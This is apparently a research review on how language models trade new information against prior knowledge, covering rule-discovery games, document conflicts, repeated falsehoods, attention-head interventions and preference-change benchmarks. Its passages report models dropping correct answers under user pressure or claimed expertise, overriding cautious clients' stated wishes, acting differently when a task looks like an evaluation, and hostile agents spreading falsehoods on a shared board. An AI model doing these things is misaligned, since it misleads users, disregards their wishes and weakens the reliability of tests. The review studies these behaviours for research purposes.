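Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026), in *FALSIFYBENCH*, offer a possible reason for such failures. In their game, a model sees three items that fit a hidden rule, such as a bat, a bird and a tarsier (a small primate). It can propose other sets of three and learn whether they fit. The examples come from a narrower category than the rule, so the model might guess "vertebrates" when the answer is "animals". Every set of vertebrates fits the rule, so proposing more of them never exposes the mistake. To find it, the model has to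 try a set that its guess rules out, such as three insects.

The best of 12 models, GPT-5.2-Chat, found the rule in 75% of games. It used only 27% of its tests to try to confirm its current guess, compared with 66% to 82% for models without extended reasoning. Across the 12 models, those that sought confirmation more often tended to succeed less often. This correlation may simply reflect that stronger models are better at both testing and guessing. But the same problem could arise with the pendulum, since a model that is sure the mass doesn't matter may never vary it, and then its data can't reveal the altered rule. The models that stuck with a promising name in the bandit games made a similar mistake.

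### Changed game worlds

Laws in SciGame relate a few measured quantities, but a changed rule in a game can also affect what a player needs to do next. *Mars* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2024) altered the survival game Crafter so that, for example, mining stone might yield diamonds, cows might attack and eating a zombie might restore health. Agents built on GPT-4 did worse in these worlds than in the normal game. An agent that wrote down possible rules after each subgoal did better than the others. *WALL-E 2.0* (2025) used the same worlds to test an agent that checks its actions against a learned model of the rules.

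GPT-4 may have done worse in the altered worlds because it expected the usual rules, but some of these worlds must also be harder for any player. Tang and colleagues trained conventional reinforcement learning agents separately in each world for a million steps, and those agents also did worse in the altered worlds, even though they had no knowledge of ordinary cows or diamonds to unlearn. The drop in GPT-4's performance therefore can't by itself measure the effect of its prior expectations.

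A later method shows how far repeated checking against data can improve a first guess. In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, 2026), the system, called Pinductor, learns small games in which the player sees only part of the board. It starts with ten recorded games and repeats these steps:

1. A language model writes a program that predicts how the game changes, what the player will see and what reward each action brings.
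2. The software imagines many possible hidden states, runs them through the program and compares the predicted observations with the recorded ones.
3. The language model receives the program's score and its worst mismatches, and revises the code.

A planner then uses the best program to play, and the new games become more data. With a single attempt at writing the program, the system won 8% of games on a task with lava and 5% on one with four rooms. With the full method, it won 83% and 80%. This suggests that a poor first program need not limit what a system eventually learns, provided the system keeps testing it. The result doesn't show that Pinductor can unlearn a familiar rule, because these were standard games whose rules did not contradict the model's training.

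The testing can correct only errors that show up in the data. In a game with stacks of blocks, Pinductor won 60% of the time, while a similar system that could look up the hidden state after each game won every time. Six and colleagues traced part of the gap to what the gripper does at the end of the row. The recorded games did not settle this, and the system's own play did not reliably correct a wrong guess.

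## What decides whether new information or prior training wins?

SciGame's altered laws were true in the simulator, so accepting them could only help a model. In an ordinary conversation, the other person may be mistaken, out of date or lying. If the partner in the cellar says the pump has to run dry for an hour first, the player has to judge whether this is an odd fact about the machine or bad advice. Researchers have measured how that judgement depends on how confident the model was beforehand, how much the claim differs from what it expected, how often the claim appears, and who makes it.

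### ClashEval

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) provides an early measurement of the first two. It tested six models on 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places, first without and then with a document that contained an answer. The researchers altered the answers in the documents to varying degrees. They multiplied most numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10 and changed a name like "Bob Green" slightly ("Rob Greene"), significantly ("Bilgorn Grevalle") or comically ("Blob Lawnface").

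The table covers the cases in which either the model's original answer or the document was right, but not both.

| Model | Followed a wrong document although its own answer was right | Kept its wrong answer although the document was right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40% | 5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 53% | 4% |

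When a document contradicted their answer, these models rarely kept a wrong answer but often abandoned a correct one. They were less likely to follow the document the further its answer was from their own. For example, GPT-4o answered from memory that the maximum daily dose of a certain drug was 20 mg, when the correct figure was 30 mg. It accepted a document that gave 45 mg, but still answered 20 mg when the document gave 300 mg.

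Models were also less likely to follow the document when they were more confident in their original answer. When the probability of that answer was 10 percentage points higher, the chance of following the document was 1 to 4.5 points lower, depending on the subject. This effect is fairly weak. Even in the subject where it was strongest, going from no confidence to complete confidence lowers the chance by only 45 points.

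A false document can also help a model answer correctly. GPT-4o named the wrong player when asked who had partnered Whitney Jones at a 2007 tennis tournament. Given a document that named "Sandy Bubbleyumya", it gave the correct answer, "Sandy Gumulya". The absurd name apparently helped the model recall the real one, so a model that rejects a claim may still get useful information from it.

### Persuasion and susceptibility

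ClashEval counts which answer a model gives, so it misses a document that shakes the model's confidence without changing its answer. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, proposed two measures that use the probabilities of all possible answers. The persuasion score of a context $c$ for a question $q$ is

$$\psi(c, q) = \sum_a p(a \mid c, q)\,\log \frac{p(a \mid c, q)}{p(a \mid q)}$$

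In words, take the logarithm of how many times more probable the context makes each answer $a$, then average these logarithms, weighting each by the answer's new probability. The score is 0 if the context changes nothing. The susceptibility score of a question is the average persuasion score over many contexts:

$$\chi(q) = \sum_c p(c)\,\psi(c, q)$$

Suppose a player gives lever A a probability of 95% and lever B 5%. A remark that changes these to 60% and 40% has a persuasion score of 0.56, while one that changes them to 99% and 1% scores only 0.02. If the player hears both kinds of remark equally often, the question of which lever to pull has a susceptibility of 0.29, the average of the two scores. The persuasion score measures how far the probabilities move but not in which direction, so a remark can score highly even if it makes the player less likely to do what it recommends.

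Du and colleagues tested Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion weights on 122 kinds of question, such as what a country's official language is. For nearly every kind, contexts that mentioned the person or place in question swayed the models' answers more than irrelevant ones did. Adding a word like "definitely" made contexts consistently more persuasive for yes-no questions but not for open ones. In the model with 6.9 billion weights, context swayed answers about real people and places significantly less than answers about invented ones for 73 of the 122 kinds of open question. Context also tended to have less influence the more often a name and its answer had appeared together in the training text, though the correlation was modest (−0.23).

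### Newer models

Confidence still matters in more recent models, but so does how the conflict arises. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked five models 450 questions, such as who directed a certain film. He presented a false sentence either directly before the question or after the model had answered.

When the false sentence came before the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models had committed to an answer before seeing the false sentence, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. Some of this drop may be due to the wording of the second prompt, which also announced that a new source disagreed and could have made the models more cautious.

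In the second set-up, the models followed the false sentence less often when the subject was famous. For every tenfold increase in a subject's Wikipedia page views, the odds that a model would follow it fell by about 60% to 70%. Llama 4 Maverick followed it for 85% of the obscure subjects and 54% of the famous ones. Its first answers about obscure films were probably often guesses, and it is reasonable to change a guess when given new information.

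A rate of 99% does not mean that newer models are more easily misled than those in ClashEval, because someone who writes "The director of this film is David Nutter. Who directed it?" may want the model to take the first sentence as given. When Jeripity Venkata told the models to answer only from the document, they nearly always followed it. When told to use their own knowledge, they still followed the same false sentence 6% to 71% of the time, depending on the model. The instruction therefore accounts for much of the behaviour, although a model at the upper end still often copied a claim it had been told to set aside.

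The wording of a prompt can matter even when it gives no such instruction. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 open models with false statements like "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about the capital. Replacing the question with an unfinished sentence that began "Of course, the capital of" changed the share of memorised answers by as much as 95 percentage points in Qwen3-14B. In one Pythia model, inserting a paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of answers that matched the false statement from 29% to 93%. In other model families, such paragraphs often lowered that share.

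A fluent passage that elaborated on the false claim made all 31 models more likely to accept it. Larger models generally kept their memorised answers more often. Most models also kept them more often for frequently mentioned countries, but this effect disappeared in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, possibly because they were trained on so much text that they memorised even obscure capitals well.

Fouilhé and colleagues also ran a prior-only condition, which left out the false statement. When the prompt named the wrong author for a book, smaller models almost never gave the real one. But they couldn't name the real author in the prior-only condition either, so the false statement wasn't overriding knowledge from their training.

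A speaker can also introduce a falsehood without asserting it. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tests this on Minerva-7B, a small model, keeping the 25 facts, the question and the request to correct any error the same throughout. The model repeated the falsehood in 18 cases when the wording presupposed it and in 3 when it appeared as a false premise.

### The same falsehood fifty times

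A speaker who repeats a claim adds no new evidence, so a good reasoner would ignore the repetition. In a 2026 study in *Scientific Reports*, Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues at the University of Arizona tested whether language models ignore it. They wrote 100 false statements, such as "Cheese is green" and "All spiders are venomous to humans", and put each to seven models 50 times in a row, keeping the whole conversation in the context (Hedrih, 2026, *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*).

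Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rate, affirming the falsehood in 4 of 5,000 responses (0.08%). GPT-3.5 had the highest, at 12.3%, followed by Gemini 1.5 Pro at 3.1%. GPT-3.5 affirmed 3 of the 100 statements the first time they were presented and 18 the fiftieth time. These rates slightly overstate how often the models affirmed the falsehood, because responses that rejected it but introduced another serious error also counted as affirmations.

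GPT-3.5's conversations fell into four patterns. Most often, it rejected the statement throughout. In other conversations, it agreed throughout, switched rapidly between agreeing and rejecting from early on, or rejected the statement at first, then agreed and began switching back and forth. The researchers call this switching "reverberation".

The repetitions probably pushed the model's probability of agreeing towards one half, where the random choice of words can produce either answer. This would explain why its replies switch between agreement and rejection instead of shifting gradually from one to the other. The earlier replies also stay in the context, and once they include both answers, either one has a precedent. Measuring the probability of agreement at each turn would show whether it rises and falls sharply or stays near one half.

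Obscure statements made up 18% of the prompts and 23.4% of the affirmations, so the models were about 1.4 times as likely to affirm an obscure statement as any other. Kelley reports in *Study*, the university's announcement, that all seven models were more vulnerable on obscure topics, in line with the findings on confidence. In another experiment, the researchers argued with the models and finally insulted them. DeepSeek-R1 affirmed the falsehoods most often, in 22.2% of its responses, but many of its replies were sarcastic and hard to classify.

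These models date from 2025 or earlier, and Queen and Zou found that the tendency to drop a correct answer when a user objects has mostly faded. But *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a November report by UNESCO and University College London in which all 15 models tested gave up a significant share of their correct answers about climate under pressure, mostly at the first objection. The report doesn't break the results down by model, so weak models could account for much of the effect. In Illingworth's own 27 conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, ChatGPT stopped correcting false claims after the user claimed to be a scientist. The sample is small, but it suggests that claimed expertise can still lead a model to favor what a user says over its training.

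Repetition also matters when several agents share information. In one experiment in *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026), hostile agents on a shared message board falsely claimed that someone was travelling all week and couldn't attend a meeting. The researchers took 220 cases in which an agent had believed this and asked the agent again. It repeated the falsehood 58% of the time with the full conversation in view, 50% after they removed the single most influential message, and 2% after they removed the repeated claims as well. Evidently, the remaining copies could sustain the belief after one was removed. The agents had no prior knowledge of the person's travel plans, though, so the result is weak evidence about how many repetitions it takes to override a fact from training.

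### Telling a falsehood from a surprise

A model that ignored everything its users said would get a perfect score in the repetition experiment but fail every altered law in SciGame. ScholarPeer's *Repeated Falsehoods Can Make AI Models Change Their Minds* (2026) describes the repetition experiment as a test of holding a correct position rather than of discovering a new truth. Making a model more resistant to what users say helps it hold correct positions but makes it worse at discovering new truths.

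Wu and colleagues tried to fix the errors in ClashEval, but reducing one kind of error increased another. They compared the model's confidence in its answers with and without the document, adjusted for models generally being more confident with a document, and kept the answer with the higher adjusted confidence. On the scale of the table above, the share of right answers that GPT-4o gave up for a wrong document fell from 61% to about 21%, but the share of wrong answers that it kept despite a right document rose from 4% to about 17%.

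Overall accuracy rose from 62% to 75% because the test gives both kinds of case equal weight. Most documents in everyday use are more reliable than those in the test. By a rough calculation, the correction improves accuracy only if the model, rather than the document, is right in at least a quarter of these conflicts.

A model could use several clues to do better. One is whether the fact is a kind that changes. Argentina's footballers were world champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final, as Fouilhé and colleagues note, so a model trained before the final should readily accept a new champion. Poland is much less likely to get a new capital. Suppose a source makes a given claim 19 times as often when the claim is true as when it is false. By Bayes' rule, hearing the claim from that source should raise odds of 1 to 3 that Spain is the champion to better than 6 to 1, but odds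 of 1 to 1,000 that London is Poland's capital to only about 1 to 53.

Independent support is another clue, as when two strangers separately report the same result. A model with tools can also check the information itself, just as the player in the cellar example can try the lever. These clues aren't always available, and a model can't be sure which facts have changed since its training ended.

Many methods for handling conflicts between a model's knowledge and a document have a fixed preference for one side. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) instead keeps both the model's fact and the document's in the answer, attaches a learned confidence to each of the model's facts, and represents trust in the context as an explicit prior. A developer could then set that trust higher for an official record than for an anonymous post. Someone still has to estimate how reliable each source is, but the estimate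 is visible.

### Attention heads that favour one side

The experiments described so far vary the prompt and observe the answer, but other researchers have intervened inside the model. These language models are transformers, networks that process text in a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads that draw on earlier words.

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, looked for attention heads that determine whether a model answers "Warsaw" or "London" when the prompt states that London is Poland's capital. For each of the 384 heads in Pythia-1.4b, they calculated how much its output raised the score of one city relative to the other. Some heads consistently raised the score of the memorised capital, while others raised the score of the one given in the prompt. The researchers then picked one head of each kind and multiplied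 its output by a chosen factor.

| Intervention in Pythia-1.4b | Answers from the context | Memorised answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 43% |
| Memory head multiplied by −0.7 | 86% | 4% |
| Memory head strengthened | – | 50% |

Multiplying one attention head's output by a negative factor was enough to reverse the model's preference. This does more than remove the head's contribution, because it turns support for the memorised answer into opposition. The result therefore shows that this head can change the model's choice, but not that it normally determines that choice. Shifting the model back towards the memorised answer was harder, possibly because other parts of the network store the facts.

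The effect was also narrow. On a set of facts about other subjects, such as which company makes a product, the same interventions made both kinds of answer less common and invalid answers more common. The memory head mainly promoted geographical words, so it does not act as a general switch between memory and context. Fouilhé and colleagues cite later work in which memory heads and context heads swapped roles when the degree of conflict changed slightly. In their own measurements on newer models, the two answers separated clearly only in the second half of the layers in every model family they examined.

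A model still stores a fact when competing information overrides it in the answer. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* reports that the true answer could still be read from Minerva-7B's internal layers in 25 of the 29 errors that could be examined this way.

### Words that take on a new arrangement

Context can also change how a model represents familiar words. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple" and "bird", on a hidden four-by-four grid. They generated a long list by moving at random from one word to a neighbour and gave the list to Llama 3.1 8B. The model had to continue the list with a neighbour of the last word.

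Inside the model, each word corresponds to a list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in space. Park and colleagues measured whether neighbours on the grid were also close together in that space, with

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert x_i - x_j \rVert^2$$

where $x_i$ is the point for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise. As the list grew, $E$ fell and the points came to form a recognisable grid. Soon after $E$ reached its minimum, the model's accuracy rose sharply.

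The researchers then arranged the days of the week in a ring in the wrong order. In the model's representation, the usual order remained in the two directions along which the points varied most, and the new order appeared in the next two. With enough context, the model still followed the new order accurately, so the new information determined its answers even though the prior remained dominant in the representation.

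It is less clear that the new arrangement causes the right answers. In a preliminary test, Park and colleagues found that altering the points along the main directions affected accuracy. But *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) describes a rival explanation based on induction heads, which find earlier occurrences of the current word and copy what followed. If "car" followed "apple" earlier, an induction head makes "car" more likely after the next "apple". A model could list valid neighbours this way without representing the grid as a whole.

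A model that has learned a real map of the grid should also be able to use it for other tasks. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reproduced the reorganisation but found that models often couldn't use the new representations flexibly. So the reorganisation seems reliable, at least in open models of this size, but it is weak evidence that a model has understood a new structure.

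### Copying or recognising

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained small two-layer transformers from scratch, which let them control exactly what the prior contained. The training data came from $K$ Markov chains, random processes that each generated sequences of symbols from a set of ten. The probability of the next symbol depended only on the current one, and each chain had its own table of these probabilities.

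A network can predict such a sequence in two ways. It can count what has followed the current symbol so far, which works for any chain. Or it can recognise which of the $K$ training chains produced the sequence and look up that chain's table in its weights. Recognition needs a shorter sequence, but it fails on a new chain.

Gibson and colleagues found a separate circuit for each method. They traced the circuits by replacing the signal on one internal connection at a time with its average and measuring how the predictions changed. An induction head does the counting. The recognition circuit averages information from the whole sequence into a summary called a task vector. When they inserted the task vector from a sequence of chain B while the network processed a sequence of chain A, its predictions followed its memory of chain B instead of the sequence it was given.

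The variety of the training data determined which circuit won:

- With fewer than about 94 chains, the networks learned to recognise them and did not generalise to new ones.
- With more than that, they first learned to count, but long training could still turn them into recognisers.
- Above roughly 7,000 chains, by the researchers' extrapolation, counting should remain for good, because the network can't store so many tables reliably.

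The lower threshold depends on which circuit develops faster. When Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of the counting circuit without changing the network's design, the threshold about doubled. When they sped up memorisation by giving the network the identity of each chain, the threshold rose tenfold.

The thresholds won't carry over to large language models, which have many more layers and learn from text rather than ten symbols. A large model can also contain both kinds of circuit and use them side by side, as Pan and colleagues' separate measurements of task recognition and task learning suggest. But the competition may arise for the same reason. A familiar explanation lets a model predict well from very little context, so training rewards relying on it whenever the data are repetitive enough to make it right.

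## Does a model notice when something it was told has stopped being true?

Old and new information can also both come from the conversation. Suppose the partner in the cellar explains that lever B starts the pump. An hour later, the partner says either "lever A starts it now" or "the electrician came this morning and swapped the two cables". Only the first remark states the change, so a player who hears the second has to work out that the earlier explanation no longer holds.

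A user can also state a change in preference, as in "From now on, just give me the short version," or only imply it. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an implied change. A user who enjoys Socratic discussion, in which the assistant answers with questions, later mentions that she has become a chief executive. She now prefers direct advice but never says so. Her promotion is a weaker clue than the electrician's visit, because it only makes a change of taste somewhat more likely, while swapping the cables settles which lever works.

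### HorizonBench

HorizonBench, released in April 2026 and revised in November, tests whether models notice implied changes. Real conversations don't record when a preference changed, so Li and colleagues worked backwards. Their software decided what each simulated user wanted and when that changed, and language models then wrote conversations to match:

1. Each user gets a profile and a set of linked preferences, such as diet and choice of restaurant.
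2. Life events occur over six months. Each has a 15% chance of changing the user's preferences, and a change affects two to five related ones.
3. A short conversation mentions the event but not the new preferences. Later conversations follow the new preferences and may reveal them.
4. Once a preference has gone unexpressed for more than 30 days, the software can create a situation in which the assistant's reply should depend on it. This becomes a test question.

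The histories of the 360 users average about 4,300 turns and 163,000 tokens. Each question offers five replies that all suit the situation but reflect different values of one preference. In one example, a restaurant owner is nervous about a radio debate and asks for a confidence boost. She liked to hear stories in September, but by November, after events that included a fire at her restaurant, she preferred step-by-step plans. The options are a story (the outdated choice), a three-step plan (the correct one), reflective questions, quick tips and open-ended sympathy.

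Li and colleagues kept a question only if five models all got it wrong without the history, which left 4,245 questions, or 9.4% of the candidates. This filter removes questions that a model can answer from the options alone. It also means the correct reply is usually one models don't favour by default, so a model that ignores the history should score well below the 20% expected from random guessing.

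Of the 25 models in the main test, Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest at 52.8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 41.2% and GPT-5 scored 13.5%. The average score was 25.1% on changed preferences and 27.9% on unchanged ones, so most of the difficulty does not come from the change.

Li and colleagues emphasise that every model did worse on changed preferences and that the outdated reply made up more than 25% of each model's errors. The share would be 25% if errors fell evenly on the four wrong options. But the average was only 29.2%, and the excess comes almost entirely from questions that OpenAI's o3 generated. On those, the outdated reply made up 38.2% of errors, compared with 25.7% and 24.6% on questions from the other two generators.

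### Stating the change

A smaller test provides much better evidence. For 200 questions about changed preferences, Li and colleagues kept only the relevant conversations: those that expressed the old preference, the one that mentioned the event, and any that later expressed the new preference. In a second version, they added one sentence in which the user states the new preference. In a third, the model read the relevant conversations, wrote up to 400 words of notes and answered from them. The researchers told it to record any preference that had changed, and why.

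| What the model saw | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Relevant conversations, change implied | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| Relevant conversations, change stated | 49.0% | 69.0% |
| Its own notes, change implied | 21.5% | 42.0% |

Cutting the history to a median of 5,300 tokens didn't help, so the models weren't failing because the chat history was too long. When the change was implied, Astra chose the outdated reply on 76 questions, about half of its errors. Stating the change corrected 33 of these, while 6 items moved the other way. Argon chose the outdated reply on 47 questions, and stating the change corrected 27. A paraphrase that conveyed the new preference without naming it worked nearly as well, so the models weren't just matching words in the added sentence to words in a reply.

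Both models did worse when they took notes. Argon lost 16 points and chose the outdated reply on 63 questions, up from 47. Li and colleagues report that Astra also chose outdated replies more often, but their own figures show its count falling from 76 to 70. Taking notes probably hurt because a summary tends to keep "likes stories" and drop the details of a fire or a promotion, which are the only clue that the preference may have changed.

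Searching the history has a similar weakness. A standard keyword search based on the question found the conversation about the event for 18.5% of questions, slightly less often than picking turns at random did. The relevant conversation may not resemble the question, as when the conversation is about a fire and the question is about how to boost someone's confidence.

### Stated changes and attention

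When someone tells a model that something has changed, the model doesn't have to infer the change, but the old statement remains in the context and can still determine the answer. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Context Changes* with 1,200 dialogues in which a user states preferences for food, music and learning style, revises them, and then asks what one of them is now.

When the preference had changed only once, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, gave the current value in 88 of 120 dialogues. When a later remark mentioned the old value again, it gave the current value in 25 of 120. But in that remark the user said they were "still thinking about" the old value, which a person might also take as a change of mind.

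Guo and colleagues therefore ran a follow-up in which the user made clear that the old value was out of date. Moving this remark closer to the question still raised the share of outdated answers from 14.8% to 36.7%. The ambiguity can't explain that increase, because the wording was the same in both positions. GPT-4o gave no outdated answers in either position.

Their explanation is that the model retains the new value but pays too much attention to the old ones. In a simplified model with a single layer, the odds that the answer is the current value rather than any of $k$ old ones are

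$$\frac{P(\text{current})}{P(\text{any old value})} = \frac{e^{s_c/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{s_j/T}}$$

where $s_c$ is the attention score of the current value, $s_j$ that of old value $j$, and $T$ a constant that sets how much differences in score matter. Suppose the current value gets twice as much attention as each old one. It then wins two times in three against one old value, but only one time in three against four.

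Measurements inside the models support the first half of this explanation. When Qwen gave an outdated answer, a linear probe on its final layer still assigned the current value an average probability of 85%. The evidence on attention is mixed. Old values took a 19.4-point larger share of Qwen's attention when it gave outdated answers than when it answered correctly, but the difference for Llama 3.1 8B was 1.2 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

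An intervention in Qwen gives better evidence of cause. Guo and colleagues took the internal signals that let old values attract attention and replaced them with the signals from a matching prompt that Qwen had answered correctly. Qwen then favoured the current value more strongly, which closed about half of the gap between failed and successful runs.

They also tested a repair that leaves the weights unchanged. In selected attention heads, they add an amount $\beta$ to the current value's scores and subtract it from the old values' scores. This multiplies the ratio of current to old attention by $e^{2\beta}$, or about 7.4 when $\beta = 1$. They compared the repair with writing the current value into the prompt as a reminder.

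| Model | Original accuracy | With attention shifted | With a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 16% | 95% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | 89% | 65% |
| Mistral 7B | 5% | 81% | 98% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47% | 92% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 41% | 42% | 99% |

The software adjusted $\beta$ to each prompt for the first four models and used a fixed $\beta$ for the last, which may be why the repair had almost no effect on that model. Both methods also depend on a program to identify the current value beforehand. The program looks for phrases that announce an update, so neither method would help with a change that nobody states.

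Stronger models handle simple stated changes well. In prompts with 256 old values, GPT-4o gave an outdated answer 32 times out of 36, whereas GPT-5 and a Gemini model made no mistakes. But on logs of 2,048 warehouse or software operations, GPT-5.6 Sol answered only 9 out of 40 correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 only 18. Each operation in these logs moves items that earlier operations have already moved, so one mistake can make the final answer wrong. This task therefore tests keeping track of many changes more than noticing that a statement is out of date.

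### Inference, action or a misread test?

Astra still got half of the HorizonBench questions wrong when the new preference was stated, so inference doesn't seem to be its only problem. Some of these errors may come from misjudging the replies. When Astra read single replies alongside the five possible values, it named the intended value for 81.6% of them. This suggests it would have scored very roughly 80% if it had always looked for the reply that matched the stated preference, far above the 49% it achieved.

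Much of the remaining shortfall therefore looks like a failure to act on available information, similar to the gap between knowing and doing in bandit games. Jang and colleagues found the opposite error with a similar cause, as their models applied preferences even when they could recognise them as unsuitable. The forum post *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* describes a model that updated its internal estimate of a user's age as soon as the user announced a different age, but made poor use of that estimate in its replies.

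Part of the problem is still inferring that a preference has changed. In 109 of the 200 questions, the event was the only evidence of the change. With the change implied, Argon got 51.4% of these right and Astra 20.2%. In a separate check on 36 questions of this kind, the majority of three human annotators chose the intended value 83.3% of the time. Their task was easier, because they saw the old preference next to the conversation about the event and chose between short labels rather than full replies. Argon's score shows that a current model can often make the inference, but not reliably.

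A model may also understand the change but interpret the task differently from the researchers. For each question, the model must choose the reply that best fits the user's preferences, and a nervous speaker might have good reasons to want a story on one particular evening. Astra's results on underspecified requests suggest that it is especially sensitive to wording.

Barlark's *Your Assistant Remembers Everything You Said and Believes None of What Happened* (2026), a blog post written by an AI, describes a study of this effect. According to the post, models noticed implied changes more often when the researchers presented the exchange as an ordinary conversation instead of an evaluation, but they also began to override preferences that users had stated outright. This secondhand account is weak evidence. If the result holds, some errors in tests like HorizonBench come from how models respond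 to being tested, and correcting those errors could make models too quick to assume a change.

The answer format can also affect which errors a model makes. On another benchmark, Guo and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B was about 70% accurate both when it wrote its own answers and when it chose from a list. But outdated preferences accounted for 82% of its errors in written answers and 29% in multiple-choice answers. HorizonBench's multiple-choice questions may therefore understate how often models rely on outdated preferences.

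To separate these explanations, a researcher could ask the model to name the user's current preference, then ask it in a separate call to pick the reply that fits. An error in the first answer would suggest that the model inferred the preference incorrectly, and an error only in the second would suggest that it failed to act on what it had inferred. If asking for the preference first removed most of the errors, the original question probably hadn't prompted the model to check for a change.

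Agents often fail to check for changes caused by outside events too. In *BlindToChange*, Pruthi (2026) gave agents that could search the web tasks such as planning a trip, where a recent event, perhaps a museum closing, had ruled out an obvious suggestion. The agents did up to 27.5 points worse than when Pruthi asked them about the event directly. In more than half of the failures, they hadn't searched directly for whether the relevant fact had changed.

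### When the old preference still holds

HorizonBench counts it as an error when a model sticks with a user's old preference after a life-changing event, but in real life the old preference is often the better guess. To make their simulated users realistic, Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Participants described an experience they had planned, chose six of their preferences it might affect, and rated those preferences on a seven-point scale before the event and two weeks later. Only 17.5% of the 470 events were followed by a shift of three points or more in two to five of the six ratings.

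When that happened, an average of 2.6 of the six ratings moved that far. The chance that a given one of the chosen preferences changed was therefore about $0.175 \times 2.6/6$, or 8%, leaving aside events where only one rating moved or all six did. By Bayes' rule, a model should think a change more likely than not only if the event is at least 12 times as common among people whose preference changed as among those whose didn't. A diagnosis of coeliac disease would easily pass that test for someone who likes fresh bread, but a promotion might not for someone who likes Socratic discussion.

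The true figure for major events could be much higher, because the planned experiences were probably milder than a fire or a new career, and most participants were under 40 and worked in data annotation or AI training. But 59% of HorizonBench's questions concern a changed preference, so a model with realistic expectations about how often people's preferences change would keep the old preference too often to score well.

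A new preference also doesn't always replace the old one. *Cupid* (2025), a benchmark of 756 interaction histories, assumes that preferences depend on context, so someone may want blunt comments on a work report and gentle ones on a poem. The test in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) includes subtle changes that leave the old preference valid, and some users whose preferences never change.

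Even a plainly stated new answer may be noise. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Nandi, 2026) cites a US survey in which 41% of households gave a different answer about their willingness to take financial risks when asked again two years later. Nandi had seven language models advise 800 households, and changing only that answer moved the recommended share of stocks by 24 to 35 percentage points.

Telling the models that such answers are unreliable made some of them steadier, but it also led them to override cautious clients' wishes. For clients unwilling to take any risk, the models recommended 22% in stocks instead of 4%. Asking a single clarifying question worked much better. In a scripted test, it cut the average swing from 33.5 points to 1.9 when the client corrected a mistaken answer, and the models still adjusted their advice when the client confirmed a real change.

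## What does a model carry over from one attempt to the next?

Suppose the player in the cellar opens the valve and pulls lever B straight away. The pump stalls. The player then pulls lever A, which empties the roof tank, and the game ends with a score of 0. The next game's context contains nothing from this one unless the harness puts it there, so what a model can learn over several games depends on what the harness keeps.

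### Records, reflections, rules and workflows

The table shows what four common methods might keep from this failed game.

| Method | What the next game's context might contain |
|---|---|
| Full record | Open valve: the gauge rises. Pull lever B: the pump stalls. Pull lever A: the roof tank empties. Score: 0. |
| Written reflection | I pulled lever B while the gauge was still moving. Next time I will let it settle first. |
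| Extracted rule | Lever B does not start the pump. |
| Reusable workflow | Nothing, if the method draws workflows only from successful games |

The reflection happens to be right and the rule wrong, but a model could have drawn either from this game, because a single failure doesn't show whether the lever or the timing caused it. Carrying over the full record keeps both explanations possible but makes the context longer.

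*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) was an early demonstration of written reflections. After a failed attempt, a language model wrote a short comment on what went wrong, and the next attempt's context included the last one to three comments. An agent built on GPT-3 completed 130 of 134 household tasks in the text world ALFWorld within 12 rounds of retries, about 22 percentage points more than an agent given the same retries without reflections. On 100 general-knowledge questions, adding reflections raised accuracy by 8 points over keeping only the record of the latest attempt. But each retry repeated the same task, so a comment as narrow as "the spatula is in the third drawer" was enough.

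Later methods are designed to store information that also helps with other tasks. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) lists several of them. ExpeL collects general insights, which the model can add, edit, upvote or downvote, and ExpeL deletes any insight whose count falls to zero. Agent Workflow Memory stores reusable sequences of steps. ACE updates a playbook in small increments, because repeated rewriting tends to remove detail.

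### Learn2Play Bench

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these methods on 20 new text games, released in October. On each turn, the player reads a description of the situation and picks from a list of valid actions. The player isn't told the rules, some of which contradict common sense. In SynergyCorp, an office game, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted, but hard work doesn't. Outcomes are deterministic, and each game ends with an automatic score.

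Ten of the games are fixed, so every attempt takes place in the same setting. The other ten are reshuffled, so the characters, objects or layout change between attempts while the underlying rule stays the same. The design combines several of the controls for telling learning from recall. Unlike in ARC-AGI-3, poor vision can't explain a low score.

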